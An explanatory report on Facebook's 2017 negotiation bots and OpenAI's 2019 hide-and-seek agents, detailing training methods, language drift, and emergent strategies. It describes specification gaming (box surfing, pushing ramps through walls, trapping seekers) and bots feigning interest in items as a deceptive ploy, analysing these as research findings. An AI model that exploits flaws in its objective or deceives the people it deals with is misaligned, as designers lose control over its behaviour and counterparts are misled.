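# Facebook's negotiation bots and OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents: what happened, how it was reported and what it shows

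## The two experiments and the terms needed to follow them

Facebook's negotiation bots (2017) and OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents (2019) were research programs that learned by trial and error and came to behave in ways their designers had not planned. The bots came from Facebook Artificial Intelligence Research, the company's AI laboratory. In the paper *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) described chatbots that bargain in written English over a few books, hats and balls. Facebook's blog post announcing the work that June, also titled *Deal or no deal?*, presented negotiation as a step towards "a personalized digital assistant". When the researchers let two bots learn from each other at the same time, the bots' text drifted away from human English. The paper mentions this in one sentence, as the reason for letting only one of the two bots learn. Some news coverage later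 presented it as a story about machines escaping their makers' control.

OpenAI, which later released ChatGPT, published its experiment in September 2019 in *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019). The researchers put small teams of simulated hiders and seekers into an arena with movable boxes and ramps. They had no product in mind and wanted to know whether competition could teach agents skills such as tool use without anyone writing a separate task for each skill. They expected the contest to end once the hiders had learned to lock the ramps out of reach, but the seekers then began standing on boxes and riding them across the arena, a technique known as box surfing. OpenAI acknowledged in its own account of the work that the agents had found strategies "we did not know our environment supported".

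### Learning from scores, from examples and from opponents

Both teams used reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error in which behaviour that earns a higher score becomes more likely. The program that acts is called the agent, and the score is called the reward. Training changes the agent's policy, the rule that determines its next action from what it observes. In both experiments the policy was a neural network, a large set of adjustable numbers (its parameters) that convert an input into a probability for each possible action.

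Suppose an agent has two possible moves, A, which scores 2, and B, which scores 5, but doesn't know these scores. At first the policy picks each move half the time, so the average reward is 3.5. When the agent plays B, it earns 1.5 more than this average, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters to make B slightly more likely. When it plays A, it earns 1.5 less, and A becomes slightly less likely. If p is the probability of B, the average reward is 5p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 3p, which rises with p. Training therefore pushes p towards 1, and the policy ends up playing B nearly every time. Lewis and colleagues used a rule of this kind, comparing each score with a running average of earlier ones. Baker and colleagues used a related but more elaborate rule, in which a second network predicts the reward still to come.

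In most real tasks the reward comes late. A bargaining bot received a score only after a whole conversation, and the training procedure then applied that score to every word the bot had written, weighting the last words most heavily. A word could become more likely simply because it had appeared in conversations that ended well. The agent also has to try a move by chance before training can reinforce it. If the starting policy never plays B, training can't reinforce B, even though it earns 5 points.

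Supervised learning instead trains a model to imitate records of what people did. If 80 per cent of the people chose A, a good imitator will choose A about 80 per cent of the time and average 2.6 points, because its training takes no account of B's higher score. Facebook's bots began this way, with 5,808 negotiations between people the researchers had recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The bots wrote fluent English but bargained rather badly, because they gave in too easily. The researchers added reinforcement learning to improve the bargaining, but the score for the final deal did not measure grammar, so they kept mixing in further rounds of imitation to preserve the English. The hide-and-seek agents had no human examples to imitate.

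In self-play, an agent trains against copies or versions of itself, so its opponents improve as it does. The behaviour that scores best can therefore change even if the designers do not change the scoring. Suppose B scores 5 against an opponent that has no reply to it and 1 against an opponent that has one. Early training drives the policy towards B. Once the opponent learns the reply, B scores only 1, and A, which scores 2, becomes the better move. Baker and colleagues used this kind of self-play and valued it because it always supplies opponents of a suitable level. Lewis and colleagues also wrote of self-play, but in their final procedure only one bot learned, while its partner, which imitated human negotiators, stayed fixed.

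### What designers want and what they write down

An example shows why B might score 5. Suppose the agent is a household robot whose designer wants a tidy home, and the reward counts the toys that vanish from view each minute. Putting toys back on their shelves clears two a minute and pushing them under the table clears five, so training will lead the robot to push them under the table. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes about learning systems that surprised their makers, uses a similar robot to illustrate the tension between a designer's implicit goals and the explicit objective of earning reward.

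Designer intent is what the designers wanted, whether or not they wrote it down. The specification is everything they wrote down for training, which includes more than the reward. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021), a brief for policymakers, concentrates on the mathematical objective. It distinguishes the ideal specification (a hypothetical description that fully matches the designer's wishes), the design specification (the proxy that the designer actually builds in) and the revealed specification (what the system turns out to do). *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), an article by researchers at the AI laboratory DeepMind, also counts the choice of training environment. This wider usage suits these two episodes better, but the data and the training partners need to be added to the reward and the environment.

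In hide-and-seek, the hiders received a reward of +1 at each moment when all of them were out of the seekers' sight and −1 when any of them was visible. The seekers received the opposite. Straying too far outside the arena also brought a penalty of 10. In the bargaining task, a bot's reward was the value of the items it secured, up to 10 points, or nothing if the two sides failed to agree. The environment is the simulated world and its rules, including what each action physically does. Box surfing depended on one of those rules. Data means the recorded examples, from which Facebook's bots learned their English.

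Training partners belong on the list because a policy adapts to the partners it trains with. In a small example that Lewis and colleagues reported, their reward-trained bots tended to repeat the same demand in new words, turn after turn. The researchers hadn't specified this behavior, but the simulated partner they had specified tolerated it. It worked less well on people, who often preferred to walk away with nothing.

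A specification can also fail without containing any error. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) traces misalignment, meaning behaviour at odds with what the designers intended, to specifications that are either incorrect or underspecified. The reward for hiding toys under the table is incorrect. A better reward, given for putting toys in their proper place, would still be underspecified if every toy in the training home belonged on the same blue shelf. "Put toys where they belong" and "put toys on the blue shelf" would earn identical scores there, and the difference would show only in a home where some toys belong elsewhere.

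In one of Baker and colleagues' side experiments, the agents did what the reward specified but not what the researchers expected, which makes the result harder to classify. The researchers scattered 50 food pellets across the middle of an arena. Seekers gained 3 points for each pellet they collected, and hiders lost 3. The seekers could not move during the first half of the game, which gave the hiders time to prepare. The researchers expected the hiders to build large forts around the food. After long training, the hiders instead pushed the motionless seekers into a corner and walled them in with boxes. This kept the food safe, and the reward measured only that, not whether the hiders built forts. Baker and colleagues regretted the missing forts but, in the same passage, called the trap "extremely efficient and effective". Whether this was a failure depends on whether the goal was to protect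 the food or to prompt the agents to build something elaborate, and the researchers seem to have wanted both.

### What "emergent" means

Researchers call behaviour like the trap emergent, meaning that training produced it without anyone programming it directly. The hide-and-seek agents received no reward for touching boxes, yet the hiders learned to build shelters out of them. Facebook described one of its bots' bargaining ploys in much the same way, stressing that its researchers had not programmed it. A bot would feign interest in an item that was worth nothing to it, then give the item up as a supposed concession.

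In writing about large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, the same word usually refers to abilities that appear suddenly as models get bigger. *On the Emergence of Syntax by Means of Local Interaction* (2026) rejects that usage, partly because some of the apparent jumps disappear when the models are scored differently. It returns to an older meaning, in which many simple parts following local rules produce order across the whole. A group can also behave as if it had a goal of its own, as a termite colony does when it builds a mound, though it would be odd to say that any single termite has that goal. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) distinguishes this collective agency from the emergent behaviour of individual agents, and counts the tool use in hide-and-seek as individual behaviour.

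Even simple behavior by an individual agent counts as emergent, such as running away from a seeker or, for a bargaining bot, producing an ordinary grammatical sentence. The term describes how a behavior came about, not whether anyone should have foreseen it or whether it did any harm.

### Three readings and what divides them

One interpretation of the two episodes is that the machines had begun to escape control, because the negotiation bots had made up a private language that people could not follow and the hide-and-seek agents had broken the rules set for them.

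Others see routine research, in which learning systems often do odd things and the researchers notice, adjust the set-up and continue their work.

Another view is that the designers left something out of the specification. The programs did well by the specification they had, but behaved strangely because it differed from what the designers wanted.

Part of the disagreement is about whether the bots' text was a language. Facebook staff wrote of "divergence from human language" in the paper, but in the blog post they wrote that the agents had "developed their own language for negotiating". Text that has only drifted away from English can look much the same as text with settled conventions of its own, but only text with such conventions could serve as a private code.

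Whether the bots deceived anyone is just as disputed. Lewis and colleagues wrote that their agents had "learnt to deceive", and the news agency AFP, in *Facebook gives bots ability to negotiate, compromise* (2017), said the bots could be "sneaky". But the researchers themselves describe deceit as requiring hypotheses about what the other side believes, and a bot that feigns interest because feigning has scored well may have none. Similar disputes have since arisen over claims that newer AI systems scheme against their users. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) calls on researchers in that area to rely less on anecdotes, include proper control conditions and avoid mental terms that the evidence does not warrant.

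If these effects appear only in small networks and toy worlds, the two episodes are mostly of historical interest. But Dharna and colleagues think that recent large models still exploit badly specified objectives, and that their greater abilities can make the problem worse. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise states that developers cannot fully predict or control how a model will behave. However, recent models differ from Facebook's bots and OpenAI's hiders in size, data and much of their training, so similar behaviour does not by itself establish a common cause.

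## How the Facebook negotiation bots lost their English

The bots whose results Facebook published in June 2017 wrote readable English. The strange text came from an earlier training set-up, which Lewis and colleagues had already dropped and never fully described. That set-up used the same game and, as far as their accounts show, much the same training rule, so the published method gives a fairly good idea of what went wrong when both bots learned at once.

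### The game and its human players

Two players see the same pool of five to seven objects (books, hats and balls) and have to divide it between them by exchanging typed messages. Each player also has a private list of what each type of object is worth. The lists differ, but the whole pool is worth 10 points to each player. Lewis and colleagues generated the values at random, while ensuring that every object was worth something to at least one player and that some were worth something to both. The players therefore could not both score 10, though they could often find a deal that suited both fairly well.

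In one of the published games, the pool held one book, one hat and three balls. The human valued the book at 3, the hat at 1 and each ball at 2. The bot valued the book at 6, the hat at 4 and the balls at 0. They agreed that the bot would get the book and the hat and the human would get the balls, which gave the bot 10 points and the human 6. If the bot had taken the hat and one ball instead, it would have scored 4 and the human 7, for a combined total of 11 rather than 16.

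The wording of the messages affects the score only through the deal it leads to. Once one player signals that they have a deal, each player separately enters the division they think they agreed on, and they score only if the two entries match. If both claim the book, both get zero. They also get zero if they give up, which they may do after ten turns.

To collect examples, the researchers paid American workers on Mechanical Turk 15 cents a conversation, with a 5-cent bonus for a maximum score. The workers produced 5,808 dialogues covering 2,236 scenarios, each consisting of one pool and both players' values. The conversations averaged 6.6 turns and 7.6 words a turn. About 80 per cent ended in a deal, and the average score was 6.0. He, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues*, later counted only 2,719 different words in the collection. Lewis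 and colleagues kept 252 of the scenarios out of training to test the bots on situations that were new to them.

### Learning to imitate the players

Each conversation supplied two training examples, one from each player's side. The project's public code, Facebook AI Research's *end-to-end-negotiator*, includes a sample from one player's side. It begins with the numbers 1 4 4 1 1 2, which stand for one book worth 4 points, four hats worth 1 each and one ball worth 2. The conversation follows as a single string of words, with markers separating that player's messages from the other player's, and the sample ends with the final division. The other player asked for all four hats, and the first player agreed at once, keeping the book and the ball for 6 points.

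The model that learned from these examples was a recurrent neural network, which takes in text one word at a time and keeps a running summary of it. From this summary and the six numbers, it computes a probability for each word it knows, written p(xₜ | x₀…xₜ₋₁, g), where xₜ is the next word, x₀…xₜ₋₁ are the earlier words and g is the player's goals. Supervised learning adjusted the parameters to make the words people had written more probable. To write a message, the bot draws a word from these probabilities, adds it to the conversation and draws again, until it draws the marker that ends its turn. Another part of the network takes in the finished conversation and predicts the division.

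Lewis and colleagues made two design choices that matter for the later drift. They trained the network to predict both players' words, which let it also serve as a simulated partner. They also used the same parameters for reading and writing, so any change to how a bot wrote also changed how it read its partner's messages.

The imitation bot wrote well, partly by copying. When it played against itself, 76 per cent of its messages appeared word for word in the human data. The researchers checked the rest by hand and found that the overwhelming majority were fluent sentences, at least when read in isolation. The bot also gave in readily. In an example from *Deal of No Deal?*, Lewis's slides for a talk on the project, it answers a partner who wants everything with "Sounds good to me!"

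### Learning from the deal

For the reinforcement learning stage, the researchers started with two copies of the imitation model. Copy A played against copy B, and after each game they updated A's parameters according to its score. They left B as it was. The update gives every word that A wrote a weight:

γ^(T−t) × (r − μ)

Here r is A's final score, μ is the running average of scores so far, T is the length of the conversation and t is the word's position in it. The discount factor γ, which Lewis and colleagues set at 0.95, shrinks the weight of earlier words. Training adjusts the parameters to raise the logarithm of the word's probability, in proportion to the weight, so a negative weight makes the word less probable.

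If A scores 8 when its running average is 5, the last word it wrote has a weight of 3. A word ten steps earlier has a weight of 3 × 0.95¹⁰, or about 1.8, and a word thirty steps earlier about 0.6. If the negotiation had failed, with a score of 0, the last word would have had a weight of −5 and the word ten steps earlier about −3. The weights are the same whether the words form a proper sentence or a meaningless string, because the formula doesn't depend on grammar or meaning.

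Agent A may have earned its 8 points with a shrewd opening offer and then accidentally repeated a word just before the end. The repetition would get more weight than the offer. Over thousands of games, these errors in weighting should partly average out, since the same repetition will also occur in games that end badly. But this depends on accidental wording either not affecting the deal or making it worse, which can change if the partner is also learning.

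Such accidents are bound to happen, because the imitation model gives even a very odd next word some small probability. Lewis and colleagues made them rarer by sampling at a "temperature" of 0.5, which squares the odds between any two words, so a word three times as likely as another becomes nine times as likely. An odd word still comes up occasionally, and the training rule can then reinforce it.

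### Why two learning bots could leave English behind

Lewis and colleagues reported that the text diverged from human language when they updated both bots, but did not analyse why. The training rule may explain it. Suppose a bot can ask for the ball in plain English or with an odd phrase such as "ball ball ball", and gets a deal worth 8 points if its partner responds correctly and nothing otherwise. A partner trained on human dialogues might respond correctly to the English request nine times in ten, so that request earns 7.2 points on average. The partner was not trained on the odd phrase and might respond correctly three times in ten, for an average of 2.4 points. These averages stay the same as long as the partner is fixed. The odd phrase usually earns less than the running average, so training makes it rarer.

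If the partner learns as well, the averages can change. Whenever the odd phrase happens to lead to a good deal for both sides, the partner's replies also get a positive weight, and the update makes them more likely as replies to that phrase. The phrase's success rate might rise from three in ten to nine in ten, and it would then earn 7.2 points, the same as the English one. With the rewards equal, chance decides which wording appears in more of the good games, and that wording becomes more common. If the pair came to handle the odd phrase slightly better than the English, say 95 times in 100, it would earn 7.6 points and training would favour it.

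The bots could abandon English without gaining anything from it, because any wording that both of them connected to the same deal earned the same score. Many features of English, such as articles and word order, could change without affecting the deal as long as both bots changed together.

The researchers' later comments support this account but complicate it slightly. Dhruv Batra, one of the paper's authors, told a magazine that there was "no reward to sticking to English language", according to the fact-checking website Snopes. Lewis told Snopes that in some initial experiments the team had rewarded the bots only for achieving their goal, and that the odd usage appeared "after thousands of conversations with each other". This suggests that those runs also lacked the rounds of imitation that the team later mixed in. The paper attributes the drift to training both bots, whereas Lewis's statement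 points to the missing reward for English. Drift of this kind probably required both, but no experiment in the 2017 publications varies one while holding the other constant.

Yarats and Lewis (2018), in *Hierarchical Text Generation and Planning for Strategic Dialogue*, traced the problem to the design of the network. In the 2017 bots, the same parameters determined what to propose and how to phrase it, so an update meant to encourage a tougher offer could also spoil the grammar. They built a new model for the same game that first chooses one of 50 learned codes, each standing roughly for an intention such as asking for the hat, and then turns the code into a sentence. When they let reinforcement learning change only the choice of code, the bot's rewards rose substantially and its language stayed close to human usage. When reinforcement learning could change every parameter, high rewards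 came with poor language. This is good evidence that the bots' language drifted because reinforcement learning could change their wording, though the experiment used a different network and does not show how much two bots learning together adds to the drift.

### The two fixes

In his slides, Lewis showed some lines of drifted text, including the "balls have zero to me" passage that newspapers later printed. Directly after them, he listed the remedies: the fixed partner and the further rounds of imitation, which he called supervised updates.

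Whatever A writes, the fixed partner, B, responds as a model of the Mechanical Turk players would, so the two bots can't settle on a shared new usage. Unfamiliar wording is risky for A because B's replies to it are unpredictable, but this doesn't guarantee good English. B is a small neural network and may respond to some meaningless string by conceding every item, and A may stumble on such a string as it learns. Yarats and Lewis warned of much the same thing, writing that a model can earn high rewards with "uninterpretable sequences of tokens" that weren't in the baseline model's training data.

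After every four reinforcement updates, Lewis and colleagues made one supervised update, which directly trained A to imitate 16 human examples. The learning rate, which sets how far the parameters move at each update, was 0.5 for the supervised updates and 0.1 for the reinforcement updates. Training ran for 4,086 simulated conversations. With one reinforcement update per conversation, that means roughly a thousand supervised updates. If A had begun to favour "ball ball ball", each of these would have made the phrase a little less probable, however well it was scoring.

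He and colleagues came close to testing the fixed partner by itself. They used Facebook's public code for a word-by-word bot and kept the partner fixed, but left out the supervised updates to compare the bot fairly with their own system. People who chatted with the bots rated, from 1 to 5, whether their partner had shown reasonable human behaviour. The imitation bot scored 3.8. After reinforcement learning to win points, it scored 1.7, and only a third of its negotiations ended in a deal, against 70 per cent before. It had learned to choose an offer and keep repeating the same sentence, such as "i need the ball".

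That sentence is good English, so this failure differed from the one in the discarded runs. It suggests that the fixed partner kept the individual sentences readable and that the supervised updates were needed to keep the conversation humanlike. The comparison isn't exact, because He and colleagues also gave their bots −1 for failing to agree, while Facebook's got 0. The result also depended on the reward. A bot they trained the same way to seek equal outcomes for both sides scored 3.2 for human-likeness, because it mostly made reasonable offers that people accepted at once.

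### How well the published bots did

Besides reinforcement learning, Lewis and colleagues tried a planning method they called dialogue rollouts. Before sending a message, the bot drafts ten candidates. For each one, it simulates five ways the rest of the conversation might go, playing both sides itself. It averages the scores, giving less weight to outcomes the two sides might not agree on, and sends the candidate with the highest average.

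Lewis gave an example in which the partner offers one book and wants to keep the rest. If the bot accepts, both simulated endings are worth 2 points. If it refuses and demands all three hats, the partner gives in completely in one simulation, for 9 points, and offers two hats in the other, for 6. The average is 7.5, so the bot refuses. Rollouts only select among messages that the model might have written anyway and do not change any parameters, so they could not have caused the drift.

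The researchers compared four bots: imitation only, imitation followed by reinforcement learning, imitation with rollouts, and all three together. Each bot negotiated with the imitation bot and with people on Mechanical Turk. The table lists the bot's average score first and its opponent's second. A failed negotiation counts as 0 for both.

| Bot | Score against the imitation bot | Deals reached | Score against people | Deals reached |
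|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 to 5.5 | 87.9% | 4.7 to 5.8 | 76.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.1 to 4.2 | 89.9% | 4.3 to 5.0 | 67.3% |
| Rollouts | 7.3 to 5.1 | 92.9% | 5.2 to 5.4 | 72.1% |
| Reinforcement learning and rollouts | 8.3 to 4.2 | 94.4% | 4.6 to 4.2 | 57.2% |

Both methods helped greatly against the imitation bot, and a bot using both scored nearly twice as much as its opponent. The results against people were much less impressive. Reinforcement learning alone lowered the bot's average score from 4.7 to 4.3, though it also narrowed the bot's deficit against human opponents from 1.1 points to 0.7. The researchers' claim that reinforcement learning outperformed imitation rests on comparisons like this one, between the bot's score and its opponent's. Only the bot that combined both methods outscored its human opponents, by 0.4 points. It averaged 8.0 points when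 it reached a deal, but it failed to reach one in more than two in five negotiations, often because people would not give in to its demands.

Facebook announced that its best bot's performance "matched that of human negotiators." That is fair as a comparison with the people it faced. But two people bargaining with each other averaged 6.0 points each, more than either side scored in any of the matches between bots and people.

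As for the language, the paper's main measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text that people wrote. For each word in the human test dialogues, the model has assigned some probability to the word that actually came next. Perplexity is the inverse of the average of these probabilities, using the geometric mean:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p(xₜ | x₀…xₜ₋₁, g))

where N is the number of words. A model that always had to guess among five equally likely words would have a perplexity of 5, and lower is better. The imitation bot scored 5.47 on the test data and the reinforcement-trained bot 5.86. In other words, the typical probability of the next human word fell from about 18 per cent to about 17 per cent. This is a small movement away from human usage, and Lewis and colleagues pointed out that it need not mean worse English. A bot that has learned to refuse more offers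 will be less good at predicting people who accept them.

The researchers also had each bot rank all 2,083 different human messages in the test set, and checked where the message a person actually sent came in the ranking. The reinforcement-trained bot was very slightly closer to people than the imitation bot, with an average rank of 518 against 522. With rollouts, the average rank worsened to between 844 and 860. Since rollouts pick from the bot's ordinary sentences, this probably reflects a change in what the bots proposed rather than in how well they wrote.

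Both measures test predictions of human text, so neither directly examines the messages the bots wrote. The people who talked to the bots provide more direct evidence. The researchers told Mechanical Turk workers that they were dealing with other humans, and few appeared to notice otherwise. Yarats and Lewis later asked people to rate their partner's language from 1 to 5. A word-by-word bot much like the 2017 one scored 3.56 after imitation training and 3.52 after reinforcement learning, while human partners scored 3.85. By that test, reinforcement learning with the fixes in place did almost no harm to the bot's English.

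### Missing measurements, public code and reruns

The researchers did not publish how many pairs of bots they trained jointly, how many of those pairs drifted from English, or which settings they used. Lewis described reinforcement learning in this project as "sensitive to hyperparameters", the settings that researchers choose by hand, such as the learning rate. The drift may therefore have appeared only under some settings, or it may have appeared in nearly every joint run.

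How quickly the bots drifted is almost as uncertain. The only indication is Lewis's mention of "thousands of conversations" to Snopes. The published training run was about as long, so the drift apparently did not require unusually long training. The team did not report the drifted bots' scores or perplexity, so it is impossible to tell whether they struck better deals than the bots that kept to English, or whether their text ever stopped changing. The best substitute is a graph of reward against perplexity that Yarats and Lewis made a year later, but they trained the bots in that graph in dialogues with a baseline model rather than in pairs that learned together.

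The instructions for Facebook AI Research's public code include no command for training the two bots together, so anyone who wanted to reproduce the drift away from English would have to change the set-up and guess at the rest. The only command for reinforcement learning loads the same imitation model for both bots, named Alice and Bob, and saves one trained model at the end, which fits the paper's account of one learner and one fixed partner. It also schedules the supervised updates at the published interval of four, but sets the learning rate for reinforcement to 0.2 instead of the paper's 0.1. In the sample output, both bots write plain English, and Alice, the trained bot, averages 6.93 points to Bob's 4.00, close to the published 7.1 to 4.2.

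Later researchers have returned to the game with much larger models, and some have let both sides learn. In *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024) had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model already trained on vast amounts of text, play both sides for 500 games. They then trained it to imitate the conversations with above-average scores, and repeated the process for up to ten rounds. Its average score against people rose from 0.8 to 4.9. Its conversations became shorter and its vocabulary smaller, but people could still bargain with it, and it reached a deal with them in 76.5 per cent of games.

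Liao and colleagues concluded that their result contradicts the idea that bots need human examples of the task to stay intelligible. They offered two possible reasons for the result: ten rounds may have been too few for the model to overfit to itself, and better language models may be less prone to such effects. Their training method was also gentler than Facebook's, because it only trained the model to imitate whole conversations that had gone well and never lowered the probability of words from those that had gone badly. The experiment shows that joint learning doesn't always destroy a bot's English, but it doesn't show that the original diagnosis was wrong, because too much had changed since 2017.

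In *IB-RL*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) came closer to the discarded set-up by training two separate models against each other, each for its own score. They added a penalty that grows as a model's word probabilities move away from their starting values, which partly replaces Facebook's supervised updates and requires no human dialogues. They also sometimes matched a learning model with an older version of its partner. After training, the larger pair reached a deal in 97.4 per cent of games with each other, but in only 71.3 per cent on average when each model played a copy of itself. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to conventions that each model had learned from its partner.

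The 2017 work lacks this sort of measurement, although the conventions may concern the order of offers or how to close a deal more than the words. The conventions were not private either, since the two models reached deals in 94.8 and 92.9 per cent of games with GLM-5.2, which had taken no part in the training. Models that Wang and colleagues had trained against a fixed partner often adapted worse. One fell from 89.7 per cent with its training partner to 59.6 per cent with an unfamiliar model, so Facebook's remedy of fixing the partner can leave a model less able to negotiate with others.

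*Targeted Data Acquisition for Evolving Negotiation Agents* describes a compromise for the same kind of bargaining, in which Bob learns along with Alice, but from newly annotated examples of moves he had not seen before. Bob can then change without the meaning of new messages depending only on the two bots.

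## How the hide-and-seek agents came to ride on boxes

Facebook's researchers stopped training two bots together because the bots' English deteriorated. In OpenAI's experiment, both sides learned throughout, and Baker and colleagues hoped that each side's progress would keep creating new problems for the other to solve. They called this sequence of problems an autocurriculum. The seekers solved one of these problems by box surfing, which worked because of how the researchers had programmed movement.

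### The arena and its rules

The game takes place in a square arena inside MuJoCo, a physics simulator common in robotics research. Each team has one to three players. The arena contains three to nine movable boxes, some long enough to serve as wall panels, along with ramps and some fixed walls and rooms. The program generates a new layout for every game, so an agent can't just memorise a good hiding place.

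A game lasts 240 steps. For the first 96, or 40 per cent, the seekers cannot move and nobody scores. In each of the remaining 144 steps, every member of a team receives the same reward of +1 or −1, so a team's total lies between −144 and +144, leaving aside the penalty of 10 for straying too far.

If the hiders seal themselves into a fort before the seekers can move, and the fort holds, the hiders finish with 144 points and the seekers with −144. If a seeker instead takes 44 steps to fetch a ramp and climb in, then keeps a hider in view for the other 100, the seekers finish with −44 + 100, or 56 points. Using a ramp earns no points in itself, but here it improves the seekers' result by 200 points.

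At every step an agent can combine three sorts of action. It can move by applying a horizontal force to its own body and turning on the spot, but it cannot jump. It can grab the nearest object in front of it, if one is within a short reach, and stay attached for as long as it keeps the grab action on. It can also lock an object in place, after which only its own team can unlock it.

Each agent received the positions, speeds and sizes of anything visible within a 135-degree cone in front of it, plus readings from a ring of distance sensors. It received no images, and its policy had no information about things the agent could not see, except what its memory retained from earlier steps.

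### Training both sides at once

All the agents started out moving more or less at random, and they learned only by playing each other. Hiders and seekers shared one set of parameters, although each agent acted on its own observations and memory. When Baker and colleagues gave every agent separate parameters, the same six stages appeared but took more games.

The training method was proximal policy optimisation, a widely used form of reinforcement learning that limits how far a single update can change the policy. A second network, the value function, predicts the reward still to come. If it predicts 20 more points and the team then earns 35, the difference of 15 is called the advantage, and the update makes the actions that led there more likely. For each action, the method maximises

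min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A)

where A is the advantage and ρ is the action's new probability divided by its old one. The clip function holds ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and here ε was 0.2. If an agent grabbed a box with a probability of 10 per cent and the grab turned out well, raising that probability above 12 per cent brings no further gain in this update. The caution makes sense because the games were played with the old policy and say little about how a very different one would do.

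During training, the value function had access to the whole arena, including what was hidden from the agent whose prospects it was estimating. For example, a hider inside a fort can't see the ramp that a seeker is dragging towards the wall, so the coming loss can't be predicted from the hider's own observations. A value function that receives the ramp's position lowers its prediction as the ramp approaches, which makes the training procedure less likely to attribute the loss to whatever the hider was doing when the seeker dropped in. Only the policy chose actions during the game, and it didn't have this hidden information.

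Distant rewards also had to count, because a hider that moves a box at the first step earns nothing for it until step 97. The researchers discounted future rewards by a factor of 0.998 a step, so a point earned 96 steps later counted for about 83 per cent of its value. With the factor of 0.95 that Facebook used for its bots' words, the same point would have counted for less than 1 per cent.

### Six stages in about 460 million games

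Baker and colleagues identified the stages by watching games and by measuring, both before and after the seekers' release, how far the agents moved boxes and ramps and how many they locked. The reward alone was a poor guide because, as OpenAI pointed out, it cannot show whether the two sides are improving evenly or have both stopped improving.

| Stage | New behaviour | Games played by then |
|---|---|---|
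| 1. Chasing | Hiders run away and seekers pursue them | From early in training |
| 2. Forts | Hiders build shelters from boxes and lock them | About 25 million |
| 3. Ramps | Seekers climb over the walls | About 100 million |
| 4. Ramp defence | Hiders put the ramps out of use | About 110 million |
| 5. Box surfing | Seekers ride boxes to the shelters | About 380 million |
| 6. Surf defence | Hiders lock every box first | About 458 million |

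The agents can play chase without using any objects. A hider that happens to move away from the seekers stays out of sight for a few more steps, and the reward makes it more likely to repeat what it did. Once the seekers pursue well, running is no longer enough, and hiders that happen to leave a box in a doorway do better than those that don't. The hiders learn to block the doors of a room or build a shelter in the open from several long boxes, and to lock each piece so that the seekers can't pull it away. Benson writes in *Scientists have created A.I. bots that can use tools and play hide-and-seek* that the hiders often built these forts together.

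The seekers then needed another 75 million games to learn to push a ramp against a wall, climb it and drop into the fort. Within another 10 million games, the hiders learned to use part of the preparation time to move the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there, or to drag them into the fort. They probably learned this so quickly because they could already move and lock boxes, and only had to do the same with ramps.

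The researchers had expected the contest to end with the ramp defence. The next stage, box surfing, took about 270 million more games, more than twice as many as all the earlier stages together. A likely reason is that surfing takes a long chain of steps, and the seeker earns nothing extra until it looks over the wall at the end. It must bring a box to a locked ramp, climb the ramp, step onto the box, grip it and steer it to the fort. With invented odds of one in ten for each of these five steps to follow the last by accident, the whole chain would occur once in 100,000 attempts. The seekers had already learned to climb ramps, which would have made that step more likely.

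Accounts differ slightly on when surfing began. The paper gives 380 million games, Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools* gives almost 390 million, and Doyle (2019), in *AI plays hide-and-seek, finds new strategies along the way*, gives 388 million. Doyle says that the hiders took 70 million more games to respond, for a total of 458 million. Quanta gives the same number for the final stage, so the paper's 380 million seems to be rounded.

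In that last stage, the hiders lock every box they are not using before they build the fort, so the seekers have nothing to ride. The hiders still have 96 steps to lock the boxes, disable the ramps and close the fort. Baker and colleagues did not expect a seventh stage unless someone added to the arena.

### Why the box moves with its rider

A person standing on a crate can't move across a room by pulling steadily on its edges. The crate pulls back on them with an equal and opposite force, so the two forces cancel out for the person and crate together. To move, they would have to push against something else, such as the floor or a wall.

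The move action applied a force directly to the simulated agent's body, so the agent did not have to push against anything to move. The program did not check whether the agent was touching the ground. On the floor, the agent's sliding looked much like walking, but the same action also pushed it sideways when it was on top of a box.

Without the grab action, a sideways push would tend to carry the agent off the edge of the box. Gripping ties the two together, so the force moves both. If F is the force of the move action, f the friction between the box and the floor, and m and M the masses of the agent and the box, they accelerate together at roughly

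a = (F − f) / (m + M)

As long as F is greater than f, the box slides and its rider travels with it. The rider can steer because it chooses the direction of F at every step.

Surfing got around the ramp defence because locking a ramp stopped the seekers from moving it but not from climbing it. The boxes were too high to mount from the floor, as Quanta Magazine explained, so a ramp left at the edge of the arena was still useful to a seeker that could bring a box alongside. The seekers, who had earlier taken the ramp to the fort, now took a box to the ramp and rode the box to the fort, high enough to see over the walls.

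Dharna and colleagues describe surfing as the exploitation of a bug in the physics simulator. The explanation they quote from OpenAI more specifically identifies the "actuation mechanism", the way a chosen action becomes a force. The simulator correctly calculated that a force on a body attached to a box would move both. OpenAI's researchers had chosen to let that force act in mid-air as well as on the ground, and they could have prevented surfing by making the move action depend on contact with the floor. Baker, the project's lead researcher, told Benson that surfing was probably what surprised the team most. The experiment's aims give reasons both to think surfing was unwanted and to think it wasn't.

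### Ramps through walls, leaping seekers and runaway hiders

OpenAI published short clips of four surprising behaviours, each with a caption, and Packt Hub, a technology news site, reproduced the captions. One of the behaviours is box surfing. The other three have different causes, although news stories often did not distinguish between the four.

In one clip, hiders "abuse contact physics and remove ramps from the play area". Dharna and colleagues add that a hider pushed a ramp into a corner at just the right angle, until it went through the wall. The simulator itself produced this physically impossible result, which no designer had intended. Programs like MuJoCo calculate motion in small time steps and allow solid bodies to overlap slightly before forcing them apart, so a hard push at an awkward angle can probably leave an object on the wrong side of a wall.

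Removing ramps from the arena was better for the hiders than locking them, because a seeker could still use a locked ramp to get onto a box. If the hiders had always removed every ramp, the seekers would have had no ordinary way to get onto a box, and surfing would hardly have helped them. The trick must therefore have been unreliable, or at least uncommon, in the games where surfing emerged.

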